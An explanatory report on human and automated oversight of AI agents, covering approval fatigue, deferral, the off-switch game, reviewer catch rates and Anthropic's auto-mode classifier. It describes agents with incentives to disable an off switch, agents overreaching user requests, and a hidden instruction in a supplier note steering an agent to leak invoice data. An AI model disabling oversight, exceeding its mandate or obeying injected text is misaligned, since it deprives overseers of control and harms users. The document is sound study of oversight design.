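The formula treats h as fixed, but approval fatigue can lower it as the number of questions rises. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this fatigue among users of its coding agent. Because the formula covers only a single action, it leaves out how one extra question can make every other review a little worse.

Suppose the shop handles 100 refunds a day, each for $500. Twenty have a 5% chance of being bad, and the other 80 have a 1% chance. If the employee reviews only the 20 riskier refunds and catches 80% of the bad ones among them, the shop gains about $352 a day. The other 80 are also above the 0.6% threshold, so under the rule the agent should ask about them too. But if handling 100 requests a day lowers the employee's catch rate to 40%, the total gain falls to about $121, a loss of two-thirds, even though each extra question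 looked worthwhile by itself.

The shop should therefore use its limited attention for the refunds where a review saves the most, even if that leaves out some that pass the threshold. The fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is an assumption, and the steepness of the real decline will vary between workplaces.

### Learning when to defer

The agent and the employee are each more reliable on some cases than others. An employee may be good at spotting a doctored photo but bad at checking a foreign delivery record. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) account for both differences in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If asking is free, a system should pass a case on whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. So even an unsure model should answer by itself if the expert would probably do worse.

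Mozannar and Sontag train a model to do a task and to recognise when to defer to an expert in a single process. They add "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and training rewards that answer on examples the expert got right. The more obvious method is to train the model alone, then estimate its confidence and the expert's on each case and compare the two. They object that this uses some of the model's capacity on cases the expert handles anyway. Suppose a simple model can learn either of two groups of cases well but not both, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. The model should specialise in the smaller group, but a model trained alone is fitted to the average over all cases and may end up poor at both.

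The test used small photographs of ten kinds of object and a simulated expert based on labels from ordinary people. The expert was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Comparing confidence gave a combined accuracy of 95.1%, no better than the expert alone, although the model handled 79% of the pictures. The joint method reached 96.3%, but its model handled only 52%. The test assigned no penalty to asking. Per hundred pictures, the joint method asked about 28 more times and avoided 1.2 more errors, which is worthwhile only if one error is worse than asking about 23 questions.

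A rule for deferring can also change who is harmed by errors. On a task of flagging offensive tweets, the model wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by a margin of 0.226. The simulated expert's margin was 0.03, but combining the two based on confidence produced a margin of 0.449. A shop that checks its agent and its staff separately for bias against some customers could miss bias that the rule for deferring adds.

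### Why an agent might accept being stopped

So far the shop has decided when the agent must ask. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have its own reasons to let a person stop it. They were concerned that an agent with a fixed goal has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once someone turns it off.

In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose (with invented figures again) that it thinks a refund has a 90% chance of being worth $20 and a 10% chance of costing $100. Acting at once is worth $8 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. A person who always decides correctly would allow the good refund and stop the bad one,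 so waiting is worth $18 on average.

The reasoning holds whatever the robot believes. A person who never errs allows the action if it is good and stops it if stopping is better. Waiting for that person's decision therefore can't make the outcome worse on average, and it makes the outcome strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, because the robot learns from the decision whether the action is good.

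The case for asking weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the person in the refund example decides correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth $12.40, which is still better than acting. At 50%, waiting is worth $4, so the robot should pay without asking. The break-even point is about 64%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so the car shouldn't offer one.

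They also give a general formula. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the person's probability of allowing the action, and E[π′] is how steeply that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is less certain and when the person's decisions follow the action's real value more closely. If the person approves everything, as an employee with approval fatigue nearly does, E[π′] is zero and waiting gains nothing.

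Making an agent more uncertain about what a person wants helps only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how an agent that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let that person switch it off, while one that is too unsure waits so often that it is of little use. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent has new incentives to disable the switch when the person may not see everything relevant. For example, an employee who can't see the delivery record may refuse a refund that the agent knows is due.

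The game is much simpler than a real deployment. It involves one decision, waiting does no harm, and the robot can learn only from the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. The game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person, which a company can't take for granted in an agent it has bought.

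### What should trigger a question?

A company rarely calculates the threshold for each action. It uses a trigger, a test that picks out the actions a person should see.

The simplest trigger is a fixed list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks anything on a deny list, allows anything on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. Whoever writes the lists sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do, so the lists reflect the rule's L and mostly ignore its p. Fixed lists are predictable, and an agent can't argue its way past them. But broad categories stop many harmless actions, and narrow ones take a lot of work to maintain. A list can also contain warning signs instead of actions. Lonkar's design for reading financial documents sends a document to review or quarantine if, for instance, the figures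 fail an arithmetic check or the currency is unknown.

Some designs combine several tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask a person if any one of three conditions holds: its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The agent would therefore ask about an irreversible $3 payment even when the payment is almost certainly right. A risk score that multiplies the chance of harm by the loss would let that payment through and still flag an action with a small chance of losing $8,000. This score is closer to the rule, but it requires an estimate of p.

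The agent can supply that probability, since many models will state how sure they are. Asking takes little effort, and the answer reflects the details of the case. But an agent deceived by a fraudulent message may still be very sure, and the stated probability can change with the instructions. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for probabilities under two policies, one with equal penalties for both kinds of error and one with a high penalty for one kind. Even when the high penalty applied, decisions based on the probabilities stated under equal penalties led to smaller losses for all four reviewers. This suggests asking a model only how likely harm is and applying the penalty afterwards. But this method accepted at most 2.25% of the code changes, so it was hardly usable as an approval policy.

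A company can also train a separate model to decide when to stop an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call and blocks those it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approvals, so repeated trouble brings in a person even when no single action looks bad enough to justify a question.

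### Safety Sentry

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to decide whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. They argue that labeling actions only as safe or unsafe mixes up two questions, whether an action is harmful in itself and whether this user wants it. Sharing a file may be fine, but if two files have the same name, the agent should ask which one the user meant.

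The labelling scheme has fourteen patterns. In four, the agent should go ahead, such as when it only reads data or makes a small, contained change. In five, it should ask first, including when a payment has no amount, when authority is unclear, and when an action is irreversible and has a large effect. In the other five, it should refuse whatever the user wants, including when the action would leak internal data or destroy audit records.

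To collect examples, Chen and colleagues had an AI agent carry out tasks in working copies of nine office programs, including a ticketing system, a health records system and a password manager, filled with made-up content. Two language models labelled each step independently. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set, with 92% human agreement. They held back the email program and added steps from five public benchmarks, for a total of 9,203 steps, 1,436 of them for testing. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters.

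For each proposed action, Safety Sentry assigns probabilities to executing it, asking a person, and refusing. It refuses if refusing is at least as probable as each of the other two. Otherwise, it executes the action only if executing's share of the combined probability of executing and asking reaches a threshold, and asks if it doesn't. The company can change this threshold without retraining. Raising it leads to more questions but doesn't change the refusals.

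Safety Sentry made the labelled decision in 91.02% of the test steps. It asked needlessly in 5.05% of the steps it should have executed, executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about, and refused 92.68% of those it should have refused. The best general model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the labelled decision in 72.70% of steps, with rates of 13.52% for needless questions and 14.75% for missed ones. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it had trained on thousands of steps labelled under this scheme and the other models had not. The gap was smaller on the email program, at 85.35% against 80.81%, and Safety Sentry asked needlessly in 16.49% of the steps it should have executed there. It takes about a second and a half to make each decision.

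The model also uses notes about the user. A cautious user's notes may require confirmation for a change that another user has approved in advance. In a test where adding such a note changed the correct answer, Safety Sentry was right 87.0% of the time with the note present, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate test of 100 cases, contradictory or outdated notes lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%. A shop that told its agent to approve all refunds during a product recall would need to delete that note when the recall ended.

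These figures measure agreement with the labels, not how much harm the system prevents, which also depends on how well people answer its questions. Chen and colleagues' balanced setting minimises the sum of the needless-question and missed-question rates, which weights the two errors equally. In the shop's $500 example with a catch rate of 0.8, a needless question costs $2.40, while failing to ask about a bad refund gives up about $398. Unless bad refunds are very rare among the missed questions, the shop should probably set the threshold higher and accept more questions, as long as its employee still reads them.

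## How often do human reviewers catch a harmful action?

The value of an approval step depends heavily on how often reviewers catch harmful actions. In recent experiments with AI agents, reviewers caught from about 5% to 76% of them, depending on who reviewed, what they saw and how many requests they had already answered. Psychologists studying control rooms and cockpits had described most of the reasons for the low rates long before such agents existed.

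### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where an operator monitored an automatic system that ran the process. Engineers had installed the system because it did the job better than the operator, yet they asked the operator to check that it was working well. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that detecting rare faults requires an alarm, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

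Operators who only watch also lose the knowledge they need to judge what they see. When operators ran plants by hand, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who answers an agent's request in the middle of other work hasn't prepared in this way.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on two failures. Complacency means checking a machine too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's advice, which leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag or to act on wrong recommendations. Both experts and novices show these failures. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as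 individuals. The shop therefore can't expect much from a memo telling its employee to read refund requests carefully, and a second approver may share the first one's bias.

More automation also has opposite effects on performance when the system works and when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Across 16 experiments, more automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51). Across the nine that tested what happened when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, it was associated with worse performance (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also declined with more automation (−0.29), although the individual results varied a lot.

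The contrast was sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This comparison came from a search for patterns after the main analysis, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that people cope better with failures if they have helped choose what to do.

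These correlations show that people performed worse but not by how much, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The task was also different, because an operator whose automation breaks down has to take over the work, while the shop's employee only has to notice that a refund is wrong and click no. The older research explains why attention fails, but to measure the catch rate in approvals, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

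### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic measured this in a study published in August 2026, in the article announcing automated review as the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, where an agent asked permission to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

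The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the classifier mentioned in the previous section, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

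Together, the testers and the automated reviewer caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers added about half a percentage point to what the automated reviewer caught alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. They stopped six, so the commands that were hard for the automated reviewer were probably hard for people too.

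Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop illustrates approval fatigue, though "fatigue" may be slightly the wrong word, because a tester who has read 50 harmless prompts has learned that reading them isn't worth the effort. Bainbridge made the same observation about operators whose equipment had worked acceptably for a long time.

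### How far to trust the 13.6%

Chance would move the figure by only about two points in either direction, so the doubts are about the study's design. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify changing the product's default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the share of harmless commands that each reviewer blocked. That share matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%.

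The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live system. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

The 17% and 5% figures for the decline over a session come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

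Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade them for harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review. This is consistent with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

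Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the test. Its result is decent evidence that people who approve a long series of coding commands miss most of the dangerous ones, but it is weak evidence about an employee who reviews five refunds a day and will have to explain any mistake to her manager.

### Higher catch rates in smaller experiments

Two independent experiments found that people did better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and paperwork. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions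 and allowed 94.1% of the needed ones.

Approval rates varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 reviewers approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, which many people would welcome, reviewers blocked about 68% of the actions. Yan counts some approvals as misses when the reviewer had simply decided that the extra help was fine.

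The other experiment is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the user study from the previous section that tested a conventional prompt and a display of the consequences. The table sets its catch rates beside the others:

| Test | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
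| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, consequence display | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The third column may explain much of the difference. A reviewer who meets a harmful request at every second or third prompt has good reason to keep reading. Some of Anthropic's testers, however, had answered more than 50 harmless prompts before the dangerous one. Deployed agents probably make harmful requests far less often than the agents in the two smaller experiments, so 45% and 60% are likely too optimistic for everyday work. This is a guess, because the experiments also used different people and different kinds of harm.

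### Reviewers who don't know what they missed

Reviewers can miss problems without feeling unsure, which leaves them with no reason to ask for help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants were confident even as they missed defects that had no visible signs. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports preliminary research with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, in which users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight, partly because an agent's flawed work tends to look complete and plausible.

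Professional developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. This is understandable because generated code is hard to review, but it lets through any fault the tests don't cover. At the shop, the equivalent would be approving a refund because the order number is valid.

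A company therefore can't learn its catch rate by asking reviewers how well they are doing. Yan's participants reported having a lot of control under all three permission systems she compared, including the one where they let through the most unrequested actions.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate for single actions as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. The difference suggests that companies should ask people to review plans instead of single commands.

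Approval rates are weak evidence about catch rates, though. Suppose 1% of commands are harmful. A reviewer who catches all of them and also rejects 2% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they are unnecessary, would approve about 97% of commands. A reviewer who rejects 3% of commands at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only 3% of the harmful ones. The pessimistic reading is plausible because of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment.

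The 39% figure is also a poor measure of how often reviewers catch harmful actions, because a user may reject a plan when she wants a different design or forgot to mention something. People may also ask for a plan mainly when the task is important or unclear, so the rate may differ for other tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by putting dangerous steps into plans and counting how many reviewers found them.

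Even so, the figures show that users engage with plans, and there are reasons to expect them to judge plans better than single commands. A plan describes a purpose, which a user can compare with what she wanted, whereas a single command may mean little without its context. There are also fewer plans to read. Dhanorkar found that developers already plan with their agents before the work starts, and the meta-analysis gives some support for involving people when choosing actions.

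Reviewers who only approve an agent's plan can't catch a later departure from it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The plan would have been acceptable, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that limits stay in force when an agent changes its plan. If the shop recalls a lamp, an employee could approve the agent's refund plan once, while the payment tool still enforces a maximum for each order.

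### Green's objection

If people catch so little, requiring human review may itself do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because a person appears to be in control, and let the agencies and vendors who chose the system shift the blame to the reviewer.

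If the shop's employee caught 13.6% of bad refunds, her name would be on the approvals for about 86 of every 100, even though nearly everyone fails at this kind of task.

One reply is that the evidence isn't uniform enough to support the argument. In the smaller experiments, people stopped about half of the harmful requests or more, and how many they stopped depended heavily on what they saw on the screen. Another reply is that there are reasons to keep a person involved besides catching errors. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public won't accept high-risk systems without them. That is true, but it's close to what Green warns about, since a reviewer who catches very little may still reassure the public.

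A third reply, from the consultant Dan Leiva in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, is that a company should name a responsible person and give that person the authority to stop things without penalty. But a reviewer with that authority and a 13.6% catch rate will still get the blame, so the company also has to give the reviewer a task that a person can do.

Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. He doesn't conclude that they should simply remove people. His objection to relying on human oversight seems right about reviewers whose performance nobody has measured, but much weaker where an organisation knows the catch rate and has designed the rest of the system around it.

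### Fewer prompts

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more harmful actions when they are asked less often, as they should if attention falls as prompts accumulate. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions, to the participant. These participants blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions than people who were asked about all 18 actions (53.9% compared with 59.6%).

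A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. These approvals account for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

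The drop of 20 points compared with approving every action was statistically significant. But it comes from one simulation lasting about 11 minutes, and Yan assigned some later participants directly to the group with standing rules instead of at random. The simulation also can't show whether fewer prompts help over a full working day, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The decline Anthropic measured was largest after 50 prompts. Cutting a reviewer's load from 100 prompts to 20 might therefore help even if cutting it from 18 to 10 doesn't.

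People also switch prompts off when they see too many. Anthropic reports that 62% of its users have used the mode that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Someone who never sees a prompt will catch no harmful actions, which is a good reason to ask less often even if reviewers are no more attentive to the remaining prompts.

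### Better information on the screen

Improving what reviewers see has the most direct evidence of all the remedies. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four displays, each tested with 20 people who each made 12 decisions. With only a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the display added exact details, such as the file and the recipient, they approved 43.3%. With the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor, and participants approved 24.2%.

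Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain because the adjusted difference between the last two displays, 7.9 points, had a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Neither display worked well for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

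Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the fullest display, so 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes or 55 minutes. Participants also rated the work as considerably more demanding. The display depends on software that traces where each file came from, and in a separate test that software detected 89.2% of violations. If reviewers caught none of the violations it missed, their catch rate would fall from 76% to about 68%.

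Reviewers can also become too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people find errors in the record of an agent's work, and found that a design that helped them do so faster also increased their false confidence. A NASA slide presentation argues more optimistically that showing people what an automated system is doing can reduce the damage when the system fails, without giving up the benefits of automation.

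### Time, authority and practice

Managers can also change the reviewer's job by shortening review sessions and setting a realistic quota. These changes are sensible because the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched their agents more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. The half-hour limit from the vigilance studies is a reasonable starting point for session length. But extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the display experiment, people took longest to judge the plain log, at 39 seconds, and still approved more unsafe requests with it than with the organised version.

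No experiment described here varied the reviewer's authority. Leiva, a consultant, argues that nobody will press the red button if there's a penalty for it. This is an opinion, although it's hard to disagree with. If the shop measures its employee by how many refunds she clears per hour, each refusal counts against her, but an approval has no consequences for her until much later.

Bainbridge also recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to keep their skills. The shop's employee could investigate a few complaints a day herself without seeing the agent's answer. She would then still know what a false claim looks like, and the shop could compare her decisions with the agent's.

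### Planted test cases

A company can test its reviewers by inserting harmful requests and seeing who stops them. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is technically simple, because only the text of the prompt has to change. It is less clear whether such tests make reviewers more alert. Bainbridge knew of the idea of artificially making rare events more common, but warned against doing this with computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. If the shop's employee believes that the agent often proposes absurd refunds, she may start redoing all its work. The shop could reduce this risk by telling her that some requests are tests and revealing each one right after she decides, but none of the experiments here tried that.

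Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring the catch rate. The shop can use them to test its own employee, with its own screen and workload, instead of relying on a rate from a study of coders. Estimating a catch rate of around 80% to within ten points takes about 60 planted refunds, or roughly three months at one per working day.

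## Can an automated check take the reviewer's place?

An automated check can examine every action an agent proposes without the lapses in attention that affect human reviewers. On the evidence so far, it is already a better reviewer than a person who approves requests by reflex, but probably worse than one who reads each request carefully. Its performance depends heavily on the information its designers give it.

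### What each kind of check takes into account

The shop could place four kinds of check between its agent and its tools:

| Kind of check | What the decision depends on | A rule the shop could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Which agent is asking, and for which tool | The email agent can't delete orders |
| Rule on one action | The details of the request | No refund above $200 |
| Rule on the sequence | The request and what the agent has already done | No refund before the agent has looked up the order |
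| Model-based check | Whatever text the designers pass to the model | No refund unless the customer describes damage |

Permissions are the most dependable automated check, since an agent without a delete tool can't delete an order. But they don't take context into account, so they can't prevent the data leak that Kaptein and colleagues describe, in which an agent combines two permitted steps. A filter that scans a single email does a little better because it can find a social security number in the text, but it can't detect that the agent read confidential records before writing.

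Many of the rules people want don't fit a simple pattern either. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined plain-language security rules that developers wrote in their instruction files for Claude Code. The program's permission rules match a command, a file path or a web domain, but an instruction such as "never commit secrets" is about what a file contains. In an automated count, built-in controls covered 16.6% of the developers' rules, and human labelling supported a considerably lower figure.

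### A database read followed by an email

Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action against the whole path that led to it. They write a policy as a function that returns the probability that an action would violate it:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. P is the path so far, s\* is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. An ordinary permission is the special case that uses only A and the type of action.

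Kaptein and colleagues show what P adds with an example of a database read and an external email. Suppose the shop labels its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive), with the customer database at 3 and the product catalogue at 0. The agent reads the customer database and then asks to email a supplier. It has permission for both. Their policy against leaks gives an action a score of 0 if it sends nothing outside. Otherwise, the score is the highest sensitivity label on any data the agent has accessed, divided by 4. The read therefore scores 0, and the email scores 0.75. If the agent had read only the catalogue, the same email would score 0. The shop sets the scores at which an action goes ahead, waits for a person or ends the task.

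This policy doesn't check what the email contains. A message asking when the next lamps will arrive would also score 0.75 because the agent had opened the customer database earlier. Since the agent looks up a customer in nearly every task, the shop's employee would have to approve almost every email unless the shop made an exception for replies to the customer whose order the agent looked up.

The shared record Σ matters when a violation involves several agents. A bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If the advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, each may have stayed within its own permissions, and only a record covering both agents would reveal the violation.

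When several policies apply, the system combines their scores into the chance that the action violates at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If a second policy gives the supplier email 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.8. The formula treats the policies as independent, so it counts a fact twice when two policies respond to it. Ten policies that each give a score of only 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies may block actions that no single policy would have blocked. They recommend that organisations first run a new policy in a mode that only logs its results.

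The whole proposal is still untested. In the engine from Kyvvu, a company affiliated with two of the paper's authors, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean a 75% chance of a leak, and the shop couldn't use it in the formula for when to ask a person. The simpler policies, such as "No external email until a person has approved", don't need a probability, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to take this yes-or-no form.

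### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines permissions, rules and a model. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reported its launch on 24 March 2026. Anthropic describes how it handles each action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own narrow approval rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code, because they would exempt the most damaging commands from review.
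2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, since the user can review them afterwards with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
4. If it does, the classifier goes over the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
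5. A block returns to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the program turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive in web pages and files. In Anthropic's tests, adding these two kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

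Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't verify some details of an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to delete job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a lookup or made it up. A separate scan does check tool results, and it warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to redirect it.

Control can return to a person only if someone is there. In March, Anthropic's software ended unattended sessions that reached the limit. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, says that an unattended run with no way to ask for approval continues after the limit. The blocked action doesn't run, but nobody learns at that moment that the agent has been blocked repeatedly.

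### What the error rates mean when harm is rare

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Harmful actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most of the false blocks but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The full system stops about 8 of the 10 and blocks about 40 harmless actions. The fast verdict alone would stop about 9 but block about 850 harmless ones. The reasoning step avoids roughly 800 needless blocks for each additional miss. That is a good trade if a needless block only makes the agent try once more and the missed action deletes a branch, but perhaps not if the missed action deletes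 a customer database.

The number of harmless actions blocked hardly changes with the amount of harm, so the meaning of a block depends on how common harm is:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that stop real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

A company could make human review more effective by sending the blocked actions to an employee. In the middle case, about one in six of these would be harmful, compared with one in a thousand among all the agent's actions. People seem to read more carefully when harmful requests are common, so she might well catch more of them. But she would not see the two harmful actions that the classifier let through.

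The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later. This leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. The harmless actions also came from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ from that of other users.

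Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for users who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. Its later study with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

### Evidence from real use and outside tests

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the closest thing to evidence about actual harm. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. A grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity tested.

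Anthropic doesn't say how often its safety systems flagged sessions in each mode, and a difference could change the result. If unflagged sessions contained no such harm, and the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, both modes would have the same overall rate of harm. Flagging could equally be more common in manual sessions, which would make auto mode look even better. The data also come only from accounts that had agreed to share them, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions they cover. The figures make it less likely that auto mode causes more harm than manual approval in practice, but they don't measure how much harm auto mode prevents.

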